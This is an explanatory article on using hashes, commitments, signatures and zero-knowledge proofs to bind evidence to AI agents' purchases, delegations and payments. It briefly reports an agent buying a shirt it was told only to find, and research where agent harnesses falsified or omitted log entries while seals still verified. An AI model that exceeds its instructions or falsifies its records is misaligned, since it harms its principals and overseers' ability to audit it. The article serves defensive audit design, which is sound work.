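# Cryptographic binding of evidence to AI agent actions: commitments, signatures and the role of proofs in settlement

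## What has to be tied together: evidence, action, identity and payment

Cryptographic binding attaches a piece of evidence to one particular action, person or payment, so that nobody can later pass it off as evidence of something else. The need for it has grown with AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that plan a task and carry it out by operating other software, sometimes with access to money. When an agent buys or sells, the people behind it may have to show what it planned, what it did, who gave it the authority and whether anyone owes payment. Several companies usually run parts of such a transaction, and each keeps records only of its own part. Those records can be joined using hash functions, commitments, digital signatures and zero-knowledge proofs, which are mostly decades old.

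### A purchase that goes wrong

A manufacturer tells its purchasing agent, which an outside provider runs, to buy 40 model A sensors for its machines by Friday, for at most $2,000. The agent finds a seller offering all 40 for $1,840. Before ordering, it pays another company's agent $100 for a computation that compares the sensor's data sheet with the specifications of the manufacturer's controllers. The computation finds a match, the purchasing agent places the order, and the payment goes through. On Friday, the manufacturer receives 40 model B sensors, which do not fit.

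The manufacturer is the principal, the organization the agent acts for, and it has spent $1,940. Its own files contain the instruction, which names model A. The agent provider's log shows an order for model A, but the seller's system shows the same order for model B. The bank's records list two debits with amounts and payees, but no model. Either one of the records is wrong or something altered the order between two systems, and comparing the logs will not establish which happened.

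Accurate records do not necessarily show whether an agent's purchase was authorized. In an example from Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a shopper tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 without buying it, and the agent buys one. The retailer has an order from the shopper's account, the agent provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be correct, but none links the charge to the task. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls this a broken attribution chain, in which every organization logs its own side but nobody can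 join the records across organizations.

The AI AGENT Act, a pending US Senate bill that Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. Fortune notes that the bill would not expressly require a verifiable chain of evidence across different companies' systems.

### Why one party's log does not settle it

Even if the manufacturer knows what it ordered, it may not be able to prove it to the seller. *Right to History* (2026) finds that existing agent frameworks restrict what agents may do but don't produce a record that outsiders can verify. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that most agents keep a simple log file, which a malicious tool can overwrite.

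Even if the agent provider cryptographically seals every log entry so that any later edit would show, the log cannot establish that the agent kept to its instructions. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves this, assuming that the audited party may leave actions out of its log but never invents any. The proof compares two possible histories. In the first, the agent places one approved order, for model A. In the second, it places the same order, then changes it to model B without approval, and the log omits the change. Because the log is identical in both, anyone judging from it alone must reach the same verdict in both. "The agent complied" would be false in the second history, and "the agent broke its instructions" would be false in the first, so the only safe verdict is that the question is undecidable from the log. Seals do not change this, because the entries that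 are present are genuine.

A provider's own log cannot be used to clear the provider, but it is still useful as evidence of a violation. If the log contained an order for model B, and a complete, independently kept record of approvals contained none for that model, the argument of Zhao and colleagues would allow a finding that the agent had broken a rule requiring approval.

The assumption that nobody invents entries is optimistic. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them the record was written only by the harness, the code that drives a model and calls tools for it. The paper also reports 28 runs in which one harness was made to falsify its record, half by omitting a reply from the model and half by inserting a sentence the model had never produced. The harness's own cryptographic seal verified on all 28. Even without tampering,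 one widely used harness, run exactly as released, left tool calls out of its record in 19 of 28 runs.

Comparing a record with a separate ledger detected alterations more reliably than reading the record carefully. Dai and colleagues altered records in one place and tested whether readers could tell them from the originals. The AI reader that best separated the two flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. Using fixed rules to compare the harness's record with a ledger kept outside the harness exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The detection rates may not apply to purchasing, because the tests used coding agents on tasks of at most seven minutes. The ledger's advantage should still apply, because it comes from having a second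 record that the harness did not write.

### Four cryptographic tools

A hash function H turns a message *m* of any length into a short string of fixed length, the digest:

*d* = H(*m*)

The useful property is collision resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly find two different messages with the same digest. Such pairs exist because there are more possible messages than digests, but finding one would take far more computing power than anyone has. If the manufacturer and the seller each hash their copy of the order and get the same digest, they hold the same order, byte for byte. However, a digest does not keep a guessable message secret. If the manufacturer published the digest of its price ceiling in whole dollars, the seller could hash every number from 1 to 10,000 to find the match.

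A commitment removes that weakness by mixing in a random value *r*:

*C* = Com(*m*; *r*)

The manufacturer publishes *C* now and reveals *m* and *r* later, when anyone can recompute *C* and check that it matches. A commitment is hiding if *C* reveals nothing useful about *m*, and binding if the committer cannot later open *C* to a different message. The purchasing agent could commit to its plan, including the $2,000 ceiling, before negotiating. The seller would not learn the ceiling, and the agent could not raise it afterwards. However, the commitment fixes only the text. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, stress that a commitment to a request is not evidence of the agent's internal intent.

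Neither tool identifies anyone. A digital signature does, by means of a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key *sk*, and everyone may know the public key *pk*. Only the private key produces a valid signature σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*), and anyone can check it:

Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ) = 1

The standard requirement for signatures is unforgeability under chosen messages. An attacker who can have the signer sign any messages it chooses, as many as it can practically request, must still be unable to produce a valid signature on a message the signer has not signed. This requirement suits agents well, because a seller's software can get hundreds of signed inquiries from a purchasing agent in an afternoon, and none of them should help it forge an order. Reid and colleagues observe that when an organization signs a record of what its agent did, the signature shows that the organization committed itself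 to the record's accuracy, but does not prove that the action happened.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement holds without revealing why it holds. The prover knows a secret *w*, called the witness, which stands in a specified relation R to a public statement *x*, so that R(*x*, *w*) = 1. From these it computes a proof π, which the verifier checks against *x* alone:

Verify(*x*, π) = 1

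In the sensor purchase, *x* could contain the digest of the order and the commitment to the ceiling, while *w* contains the order, the ceiling and the random value. The proof would show that the price is below the ceiling without disclosing either. This is practical for small rules. A prototype by Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández produced an 805-byte proof in about 0.35 seconds and checked it in about 0.31, including program startup. The proof guarantees only that the relation R holds as the programmers wrote it. If R compares prices but ignores model numbers, an order for 40 of the wrong sensor can still have a valid proof.

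### Five kinds of evidence

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández separate evidence of identity, delegation, authorization, execution and audit, each of which supports a different claim. People often treat all five as a single "proof of what the agent did".

Identity evidence shows who acted. If the order carries a signature that verifies under the purchasing agent's public key, the seller can rule out an impostor who lacks the private key. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) makes this protection the foundation of agent identity. For legal purposes, *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that investigators can trace keys to a responsible human without deciding whether the "same" AI persisted over time. But a thief with a copy of the key could produce an identical signature, and the signature alone does not show that the manufacturer wanted any sensors.

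For that the seller needs delegation evidence, which shows that the principal passed some authority to the agent. In this case, it is a signed statement that the agent may spend up to $2,000 on sensors before Friday. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, define delegation as a transfer of responsibility and accountability along with authority, so it matters who received what. Such evidence tends to be broad and can become outdated. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that lets its procurement agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, notices days into the negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes a deal above the new limit that the original delegation, though genuine, does not cover.

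Authorization evidence is narrower. It shows that one concrete request satisfied the applicable rules in the circumstances at the time. The request might specify 40 of model A, $1,840, this seller and this Wednesday. A click on "OK" in a chat window is not enough. In a hypothetical case from Zhao and colleagues, a firm requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment through a grant that names the recipient and the file. The agent's chat interface logs a confirmation under an employee's account and the email is sent, but the server that issues grants has none that covers it. The email therefore violates the rule, whatever the employee intended. A draft internet standard that Zhao and colleagues cite likewise states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Even a proper grant does not show what the approver understood, or that the request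 that later ran was the one approved, which requires a separate link between the two.

Execution evidence shows what actually ran. Examples are the seller's signed acknowledgment of an order for model B and the payment service's record of the transfer. An execution record can be accurate about an action that nobody had permitted. It also covers only what happened inside the system that wrote it, so the acknowledgment is not evidence of what the warehouse put in the box.

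Audit evidence lets someone reconstruct what happened and in what order. If the compatibility check finished an hour after the purchasing agent had placed the order, the $100 bought no protection, and only a trustworthy record of the sequence would reveal that. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines the goal strictly, requiring that for every action of a designated kind, the record bind together the agent's identity, the inputs and outputs, and the position in the sequence, so that no party can later deny or change any of them unnoticed. Covering every action is the hard part, given what Zhao and colleagues proved about omissions. An attacker who controls the logging software could also suppress the real exchange and preserve a harmless substitute, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns, and the cryptography would then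 protect the substitute.

### From plan to payment

In the sensor purchase, the agent forms a plan, makes a request, obtains an approval, executes the order, receives an output and pays. Evidence has to connect each of these steps to the next, and any one connection can fail while the others hold.

| Link | What has to match | How it could break in the sensor purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to request | The agent requests what it planned | The plan names model A and the request names model B |
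| Request to approval | The approval covers this request and no other | The agent presents last month's approval for a different order |
| Approval to execution | The approved order is the one that runs | Software changes the model number after the approval |
| Execution to output | The result comes from that order or that computation | The seller ships model B against an order for model A, or the checking agent uses the wrong data sheet |
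| Output to payment | The money pays for this output, once | The $100 goes out although no check ran, or the seller collects $1,840 twice |

A break at any of the first four links could result in the same box of wrong sensors, but a different party would be at fault each time. If the seller received a correct order but shipped model B, all the evidence up to execution would verify but would not describe the contents of the box.

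The two payments also differ in how well evidence can support them. Tomašev and colleagues sort delegated tasks by, among other things, how easily someone can validate the outcome and how far anyone can undo it. The output of the $100 compatibility check is data, which another computer can hash, compare or compute again. The forty sensors are physical goods, so somebody has to open the box and read the label. Anything that person then signs is a statement about the goods and has the same limits as any other signed statement.

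## Committing to a plan or an output

The purchasing agent can commit to its plan before it contacts any seller. Computing the commitment takes a tiny fraction of a second. Mistakes tend to come earlier, when programmers decide exactly which bytes to hash.

### From the sensor order to a digest

The programmers start by choosing the fields. A commitment covers only the text that goes into it, so if the plan left out the model number, it would fit an order for either sensor. The sensor plan might have five fields, written here in JSON, a common text format that pairs names with values:

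```
{"quantity": 40, "model": "A", "max_total": 2000.00,
 "currency": "USD", "deadline": "2026-12-11"}
```

The seller's software may store the same plan with the names in a different order and 2000 instead of 2000.00. Any program that reads JSON would treat the two texts as equal, but their bytes differ, so their digests differ completely. The seller would wrongly conclude that someone had changed the plan.

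A canonical encoding prevents this by allowing only one way to write each message. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, give such rules for JSON. Software removes the spaces between elements, sorts the names at every level, keeps lists in their original order and writes each number in one standard form, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5. The sensor plan becomes:

```
{"currency":"USD","deadline":"2026-12-11","max_total":2000,"model":"A","quantity":40}
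```

| Change to the plan | Digest of the text as written | Digest after JCS |
|---|---|---|
| "quantity" moves behind "model" | Changes | Stays the same |
| 2000.00 becomes 2000 | Changes | Stays the same |
| The number 2000 becomes the text "2000" | Changes | Changes |
| Model A becomes model B | Changes | Changes |

JCS standardizes how software writes a value, but not what the value means. The parties still have to agree whether an amount is a number or text, and whether it counts dollars or cents. If they don't agree on the unit, both could compute the same digest for 1840 while one reads it as $1,840 and the other as $18.40.

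If everyone keeps the original bytes, nobody needs a canonical encoding. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a set of rules for shopping by agents, uses both approaches. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, parties sign ordinary requests as raw bytes, because the recipient checks them immediately. They use JCS for evidence of a user's consent, which may pass through several companies' systems and wait months before anyone checks it. With JCS, the signature remains valid if those systems reformat the JSON, but not if one of them drops a field it doesn't recognize, because that changes the message.

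Next, the agent wraps the plan together with a domain tag and a salt:

```
{"domain":"purchase-plan/v1","plan":{...},"salt":"q7Zk1vT0xWm3Rf9LcY2dHg"}
```

The domain tag is a label for the kind of statement. Without it, someone could present the digest of a plan as the digest of a final order that happened to have the same fields. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández separate requests, contexts and policies in this way. The salt is the random value *r* of the commitment formula. The agent then hashes the whole object with SHA-256, a standard hash function:

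*C* = SHA-256(JCS(*domain*, *plan*, *salt*))

The result is 32 bytes long. The agent sends *C* to the seller or publishes it. To open the commitment later, the agent sends the plan and the salt, and the recipient repeats the encoding and the hash.

An agent can commit to an output in the same way. The agent that checks compatibility could commit to its result under a tag such as "compatibility-result/v1". The agent should include the digests of the data sheet and controller specifications it compared, because otherwise the commitment would be equally consistent with a check of the wrong documents.

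### How one digest can stand for two orders

A careless encoding can also give two different orders the same digest, even when the hash function works correctly. Suppose a programmer joins the model, quantity and total price directly instead of using JSON. An order for 40 of model A for a total of $1,840 and an order for 401 of model A for a total of $840 would both become "A401840". The agent could commit to one order and later open the commitment to either, because both openings would verify.

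*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) is an individual's draft proposal for recording which actions a system allowed its agents. It forbids joining policy files before hashing because the joined text is ambiguous. Farley adds that putting a separator between the parts does not remove the ambiguity, since a part may itself contain the separator. JSON solves the problem by putting text in quotation marks and marking any quotation mark inside it.

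JSON can also be ambiguous. If an order contains two fields called "model", one program may read the first and another the last, so JCS forbids repeated names. Large numbers are riskier because most software that follows JCS stores only about 16 significant digits. It rounds 9007199254740993 to 9007199254740992 before hashing, so the two amounts get the same digest. Some digital tokens are divisible to eighteen decimal places, so software that counts them in their smallest units can reach numbers this large with a payment of less than a cent. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text.

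### Why guessable data needs a salt

Suppose the agent had left out the salt, and the seller knew every field of the plan except the price ceiling. There are 200,000 possible ceilings up to $2,000.00, counted in cents, and a computer that calculates 10 million hashes a second would try them all in 0.02 seconds. If the seller also had to guess among ten models and quantities up to 1,000, trying all 2 billion combinations would take 200 seconds. The output of the compatibility check would be even easier to guess, because it is either "compatible" or "incompatible".

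A 128-bit salt makes the attack impractical. For each possible ceiling, the seller would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) salts, which would take some 10²⁴ years at the same speed. The salt does not make the commitment easier to change, because opening *C* to a different plan would still require finding two messages with the same digest.

OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Selective Disclosure Mechanics*, the documentation of a software library, requires salts to be unpredictable, at least 128 bits long and never reused. Reuse is dangerous because opening a commitment reveals its salt. If the agent used the same salt for its delivery date and its price ceiling, revealing the date would again let the seller guess the ceiling in 0.02 seconds.

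Prototypes sometimes skip this step. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández's prototype uses a zero-knowledge proof to keep the agent's plan private, but it also publishes the plain SHA-256 digest of the plan. Anyone can test guesses against that digest, even though the proof itself reveals nothing about the plan. Guessing would not recover a long plan with unpredictable details, but it would recover a five-field purchase order.

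### Does the seller's signature have to be random?

In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the seller signs the checkout, which is the final basket with its prices. The agent's payment mandate, a signed permission to pay, then includes a hash of the signed checkout. This ties the payment to one basket without showing the basket to the bank or the card network. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* specifies that the hash covers the complete signed text, including the signature, so a random signature can serve as a salt.

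AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the seller to sign the checkout with a scheme such as ECDSA rather than a deterministic one such as Ed25519. The rule is meant to prevent "rainbow table attacks", which use precomputed tables of hashes. A deterministic scheme always produces the same signature for the same key and message. Ordinary ECDSA uses a new random number each time, so its signatures on the same message differ.

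The rule does not concern the 0.02-second attack. To hash a guessed basket, an attacker needs the seller's signature on it. Under either kind of scheme, computing that signature requires the private key, so the attacker has to get each signature from the seller.

Suppose an employee of the card network wants to know what the manufacturer bought for $1,840. The employee fills baskets on the seller's website, collects a signed checkout for each, hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the payment mandate. With 500 products in quantities from 1 to 100, there are 50,000 single-product baskets, and trying them all at ten requests a second takes less than an hour and a half. The right basket produces a matching hash if signatures are deterministic and the checkout contains nothing but the basket. Random signatures prevent the match because the seller's signature on the same basket is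 different each time, which changes the hash.

The attack also fails if no two checkouts are identical. AP2's sample checkout contains an order number, and UCP gives every checkout its own identifier. The employee's basket would therefore differ from the manufacturer's by at least that identifier, so its hash would not match, even with Ed25519.

Deterministic ECDSA would undo the rule. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. The signer chooses a secret number *k*, computes *r* from it, and then computes

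*s* = (*h* + *x* · *r*) / *k* mod *q*

where *h* is derived from the digest of the message, *x* is the private key and *q* is a fixed prime. Pornin (2013), in *Deterministic Usage of the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)*, shows how to compute *k* from *x* and the message's digest instead of choosing it at random. The same checkout then always gets the same signature, as with Ed25519. Signers have good reason to use this method, because even a slight bias in the choice of *k* can expose them to attack, and devices such as smartcards often lack a good source of randomness.

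A seller that used Pornin's method would break AP2's rule against deterministic signatures, but the usual checks would not detect it. Deterministic ECDSA signatures verify in the same way as randomized ones and carry the same algorithm name, and UCP's sample verification code compares only that name with the list of accepted algorithms. Someone would need two signatures on exactly the same checkout to detect the method.

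AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* contains a better version of the rule, which allows deterministic signatures as long as the checkout itself contains a sufficiently random salt. In August 2026, UCP called the two versions inconsistent and pointed to an open proposal to adopt the version about randomness.

A salt inside the checkout also keeps the basket hidden in a case where random signatures do not. UCP sends the seller's signature as a separate string. Anyone who obtained that string without the basket could use the seller's public key to test guesses at the basket's contents, however random the signature was. A 128-bit salt would prevent this, but a short or consecutive order number would not, because the attacker could guess it along with the basket.

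### Revealing one step or one field

An agent may have to show one step of a plan without revealing the others. A Merkle tree makes this possible by combining many digests into one. Suppose the purchasing agent plans to search for sellers, buy the compatibility check, read the result, place the order and confirm delivery. Software hashes each of the five steps into a "leaf", then hashes the leaves together in pairs until a single digest, the root, remains. Farley uses the same construction as the public logs of website certificates:

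*L* = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ *step*)

*N* = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ *left* ‖ *right*)

The sign ‖ means that the bytes follow one another. Joining is safe here because every digest has the same length. For the five steps, the software computes:

*N*₁₂ = *N*(*L*₁, *L*₂)

*N*₃₄ = *N*(*L*₃, *L*₄)

*N*₁₋₄ = *N*(*N*₁₂, *N*₃₄)

*root* = *N*(*N*₁₋₄, *L*₅)

The agent publishes only the root. To reveal step 4, the order, it sends the seller that step with its salt, its position and the digests *L*₃, *N*₁₂ and *L*₅. The seller computes *L*₄, combines it with *L*₃ to get *N*₃₄, continues up to the root and compares the result with the published root. The digests the agent sends form an inclusion proof, which stays short as the plan grows. A plan with 1,000 steps needs at most ten digests, or 320 bytes, and one with a million steps needs at most twenty.

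The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 are domain tags. Without them, a dishonest agent could present the 64 bytes of *L*₁ and *L*₂ as the text of a single step, and one root would stand for two different lists. Both sides must also build the tree in the same shape. To reveal step 5 above, the agent needs to send only *N*₁₋₄, but Farley warns that software that pads the tree to eight leaves would expect three digests.

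Every step needs its own salt, because an inclusion proof for one step reveals the digests of neighboring steps. When the agent reveals the order, the seller also receives *L*₃, the digest of the step about the compatibility result. Without a salt, the seller could guess the contents of that step and check the guess against *L*₃.

An inclusion proof shows that the plan contained a certain step, but not what else it contained. The four hidden steps could include a second order for the same sensors from a competitor.

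A tree is unnecessary when there are only a few fields. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, by Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, defines SD-JWT, an internet standard for revealing individual parts of a signed JSON text. IETF's *SD-JWT* (2025), an earlier draft, explains the method. The issuer replaces each field with a salted digest and signs the resulting text. The holder passes on the signed text with the values and salts of the fields it wants to reveal. The recipient hashes those and looks for the digests in the signed text. Each recipient gets a digest for every field, including the hidden ones, which adds little data for five fields but 32,000 bytes for a plan of 1,000 steps.

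AP2 uses SD-JWT for its mandates. If the manufacturer approved three sellers, its agent could show each of them only that seller's entry. The number of digests might still reveal the number of approved sellers, so AP2 lets the software that creates the mandate add decoy digests. Because selective disclosure can only show or hide a field, the agent would need a zero-knowledge proof to convince the seller that the ceiling covers $1,840 without revealing the ceiling.

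### Proving that the plan came first

A plan commitment is useful only if the agent can show that it existed before the order. Otherwise, the purchasing agent could wait until the wrong sensors arrived and then write a plan that matched what it had done. A date inside the plan does not prove when the plan was written, because the agent wrote the date too.

The simplest solution is to put *C* into the order that the agent signs. The order cannot contain a value that did not exist yet, so the commitment must be older than the order. To show that the plan is not older than a certain event, the agent can include in the plan something unpredictable from that event, such as the digest of a seller's quote that contains a random quote number. Together, the two values place the plan between the quote and the order without relying on anyone's clock. To establish the time of day, the parties need an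 outside witness, such as a timestamping service or a public log.

The agent must also be unable to commit to several plans for the same purchase. Otherwise, it could commit to one plan for model A and another for model B, and later open whichever one suited what had happened. Both commitments would be genuine and older than the order. Putting *C* into the order also prevents this if the order has room for only one commitment. If the agent publishes its commitments elsewhere, each must name its purchase, and someone must ensure that each purchase has only one.

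### When a party refuses to open

Commitments are also useful when several parties have to decide without seeing each other's choices. Suppose the manufacturer asks three sellers for sealed prices. Each seller sends a commitment to its price, and the sellers open their commitments once all three have arrived, so none can change its price after seeing another's. This procedure is called commit-and-reveal.

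The committed text has to include the seller's name. Otherwise, a seller could copy a competitor's commitment without knowing the price inside, wait for the competitor to open it, and then match the price by sending the same opening. With the name included, the copied opening would contain the competitor's name.

A commitment prevents a seller from changing its price, but doesn't force it to reveal that price. Suppose two sellers reveal prices of $1,840 and $1,900, and a third has committed to $1,700. The third seller sees that it could have won at $1,830, so it claims to have lost its salt and asks for a new round, hoping to earn $130 more. Nobody can disprove the claim, because a crash that erased the salt would look the same from outside.

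The rules therefore have to specify in advance what happens if a seller hasn't opened its commitment by the deadline. The manufacturer could exclude the seller from any new round. It could also require a bond that the seller forfeits by not opening, but refusing would still be profitable if the bond were less than $130. Both measures also penalize sellers that fail to open by accident, so a careful seller keeps a backup of its salt.

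The company that runs the purchasing agent can likewise refuse to open the commitment if the plan turns out to be embarrassing, and the manufacturer cannot recover the plan from a well-salted digest. The manufacturer can avoid this by requiring the agent to send it the plan and the salt at the start, while the seller receives only *C*. The manufacturer can then check the commitment immediately and open it later without the company's help.

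### A fixed text may not be the real plan

An opened commitment, made in time and properly salted, shows only that the text has not changed since it was committed. The agent's language model wrote that text as it writes any other output, and the hash does not connect the text to the computation that later chose the order. The software around the model could request a plan, commit to it and never include it in the model's input again.

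A commitment also doesn't improve a plan. If the manufacturer's controllers needed a model C, a committed plan to buy 40 of model A would still verify. If the manufacturer compares the committed plan with the order and finds that the plan names model A and the order names model B, it can prove that they differ. It can't prove whether the language model departed from the plan or other software altered the order on its way to the seller.

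## Tying a signature or proof to one agent, one request and one use

Like a commitment, a signature or proof covers only what went into it. If the statement leaves out a detail, whoever holds the evidence can claim any value for that detail, and the evidence will still verify.

### Six fields and the misuse each one prevents

For an agent's request, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández propose a statement with six fields:

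*x* = (*id*, *hq*, *hc*, *pid*, *n*, *t*)

The agent computes its identifier *id* from a secret key. The digest *hq* stands for the request, such as the order for 40 sensors at $1,840. The digest *hc* stands for the context, meaning circumstances on which the rules depend, for example whether a system is live or under test. The value *pid* identifies the policy and its version, *n* is a nonce, and *t* is a time. Leaving out any one of them allows a different misuse:

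| Missing field | What could happen in the sensor purchase |
|---|---|
| Agent identifier | An agent that may only collect quotes copies the purchasing agent's evidence and places the order itself |
| Request digest | Someone attaches the evidence for the sensors to an order for laptops |
| Context digest | Evidence from a test run, in which no spending limit applied, gets a live order approved |
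| Policy version | Evidence made on Monday, when any seller was allowed, still works after Tuesday's policy limits purchases to approved sellers |
| Nonce | The seller presents the order twice and bills for 80 sensors |
| Time | Someone intercepts an order that never arrived, and submits it three months later |

An order needs both a nonce and a time. Nobody has used the intercepted order's nonce, so only its age shows that it is stale. With the time alone, the seller could present an order twice within a minute.

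The request also has to name its recipient. Otherwise, the seller could forward the order to a second seller, who could not tell that it had already been used because its own records do not contain the nonce. The verifier has to know which context and policy values to expect. If the seller lets the agent describe its own context, an agent under test can describe itself as live.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández compute *pid* by joining the policy's code to its version number and hashing the result. Taken literally, this method has the same ambiguity as the joined order fields that became "A401840". A policy ending in "limit=200" with version "01" would get the same identifier as an otherwise identical policy ending in "limit=2000" with version "1". A canonical encoding of the two parts would prevent this.

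### From the manufacturer's signature to the order

The simplest evidence of this kind needs two signatures. First, the manufacturer signs the purchasing agent's public key together with the agent's limits:

*D*₁ = (*pk*₁, *limits*₁)

σ₁ = Sign(*sk*₀, *D*₁)

Here *sk*₀ is the manufacturer's private key, and the limits are sensors only, at most $2,000, by Friday. The agent then signs the statement about its request with its own key:

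σ = Sign(*sk*₁, *x*)

The seller checks σ₁ with the manufacturer's public key, then uses *pk*₁ from *D*₁ to check σ, and compares the order with the limits. The seller must get the manufacturer's public key from a reliable source, such as an earlier contract, because anyone can generate a key and claim it belongs to the manufacturer.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) suggests adding delegation credentials of this kind to existing login and authorization systems. But if the agent's provider signed *D*₁ for the manufacturer, the provider could also raise the ceiling. In *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), the user therefore signs the limits, the time window and a hash of the operator's instructions before the agent starts.

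The purchasing agent may in turn hand the negotiation to a subagent, with a lower ceiling of $1,900 and only one permitted seller:

*D*₂ = (*pk*₂, *limits*₂, H(*D*₁))

σ₂ = Sign(*sk*₁, *D*₂)

Now the subagent signs the order, and the seller has to check three signatures and confirm that *limits*₂ lie within *limits*₁. If the purchasing agent had given the subagent a ceiling of $2,500, all three signatures would still verify, and only this comparison would show that the ceiling was too high. The digest H(*D*₁) stops the subagent from attaching its delegation to an older, more generous grant that the manufacturer gave the purchasing agent.

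*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) builds such chains from "invocation-bound capability tokens". The first block of a token contains the scope, budget, expiry time and maximum number of delegations. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block, and verification fails if a block widens any permission. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a chain of five takes less than a millisecond. The software rejected all 600 attempted attacks, which were of six types.

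Older tokens fit agents less well. With OAuth, the most widely used system for giving software limited access to accounts, only the server that issues a token can narrow the access it grants. The holder of a macaroon, another kind of token, can narrow its access without asking anyone, but checking a macaroon requires the same secret as making one. A seller that could verify the manufacturer's macaroon could also forge it, so the macaroon would be worthless as evidence against the manufacturer.

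Despite the name, a token is not necessarily tied to one invocation. Prakash's compact version, which covers a single delegation, lists the issuer, holder, scope, budget, permitted depth and timestamps. None of these identifies a particular order, so the seller still needs the agent's signature on *x*.

Narrowing also does not limit total spending. If the purchasing agent gave three subagents $1,900 each, every chain would stay within the $2,000 ceiling, but the subagents could together spend $5,700. To prevent this, someone has to keep a running total across all three.

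### Proving possession of the key

Some credentials work for anyone who shows them. If *D*₁ were one of these, every seller that received it could copy it and buy goods at the manufacturer's expense. Requiring the agent to sign with the key that *D*₁ names prevents this. Engineers call such a signature a proof of possession. Many systems don't require even this. Prakash cites a scan of about 2,000 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, all of which lacked authentication.

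Under the internet standard RFC 9449, *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession* (2023), the server ties an OAuth access token to the agent's public key. With each request, the agent sends a small signed object that contains the key, the type of request, the web address, the time and a unique identifier. A thief who has only the token cannot produce this object. However, the signature does not cover the body of the request, which would contain the order, so it would still verify if software along the way changed the order from model A to model B.

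A signature under RFC 9421, *HTTP Message Signatures* (2024), can also cover the body. The sender chooses which parts of a message to sign and lists them in the signature. To protect the order, it signs a header that contains the digest of the body, and the seller hashes the body it received and compares the result with that digest. The seller also has to require that the signature cover the parts it needs, because a signature over only the web address would be valid but would not protect the order.

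Neither standard can identify the person or program using the key. Singapore's framework for agentic AI, quoted in a draft standard by the IETF (2026), recommends giving each agent a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically. This would let the seller distinguish two agents from the same provider, but a copied key would still work, and the provider could replace the agent's program and keep the key.

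*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a commitment to the agent's program as the agent's identifier. The agent proves in zero knowledge that the running program matches the commitment, although a matching program can still place a wrong order. A biometric check ties the agent to its owner. Even a small update to the program changes the identifier, so the owner has to register the agent again.

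### When a signature fits two keys

Unforgeability means that nobody but the agent can sign a new message under the agent's key. An attacker may still be able to find a different key under which an existing signature also verifies. This is called key substitution, and with ECDSA it takes one line of arithmetic.

To check an ECDSA signature (*r*, *s*), the seller computes a point on an elliptic curve,

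(*h* / *s*) · *G* + (*r* / *s*) · *P*

and checks that its first coordinate matches *r*. *G* is a fixed point, *P* is the signer's public key, and *h* comes from the digest of the message. Anyone who has the message and its signature can now compute a second public key:

*P*′ = −*P* − (2*h* / *r*) · *G*

Replacing *P* with *P*′ gives the mirror image of the original point. The two points have the same x-coordinate, so the signature verifies under both keys. This also works on P-256, a curve that many agent credentials use.

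Suppose the agent that checks the sensors' compatibility signs its result. A rival computes another key, *P*′, under which the same signature verifies. It registers *P*′ as its own key and demands the $100, although it did no work and signed nothing.

The registry could ask for a fresh signature under *P*′, which the rival could not produce because it does not know the matching private key. The original signer could still pass this check, because it can derive the second private key from its own. It could then register both keys under different names and later attribute an embarrassing result to the other agent. With RSA, an older signature scheme, even an outsider can construct a second key and know its private part if the registry lets it choose all the key's parameters.

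The cure is to sign the public key along with the statement:

σ = Sign(*sk*, (*pk*, *x*))

The value *h* then depends on the public key, so the rival would have to know *P*′ before it could calculate the *h* it needs to find *P*′. Ed25519 already hashes the public key together with the message, and the signed object in RFC 9449 contains the key. In the six-field statement, *id* has the same effect if the agent derives it from its public key and the seller repeats the calculation.

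### Keeping the limits secret

With the two-signature method, the seller sees the $2,000 ceiling and learns that it could have charged $160 more. The zero-knowledge version by Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández avoids this. The public statement is still *x*, while the witness contains the agent's secret key *sk*, a random value *r*, the request, the context and private attributes such as the ceiling. A proof is valid if the witness meets four conditions:

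Com(*sk*; *r*) = *id*

H(*request*) = *hq*

H(*context*) = *hc*

Policy(*attributes*, *request*, *context*) = 1

The first condition ties the proof to one agent. The paper calls this "principal binding", using "principal" to mean the agent, not the manufacturer. The next two conditions tie the proof to one request and one context, and the last applies the rules. The seller, which needs the order anyway, receives it separately, hashes it and compares the digest with *hq*, but never sees the ceiling.

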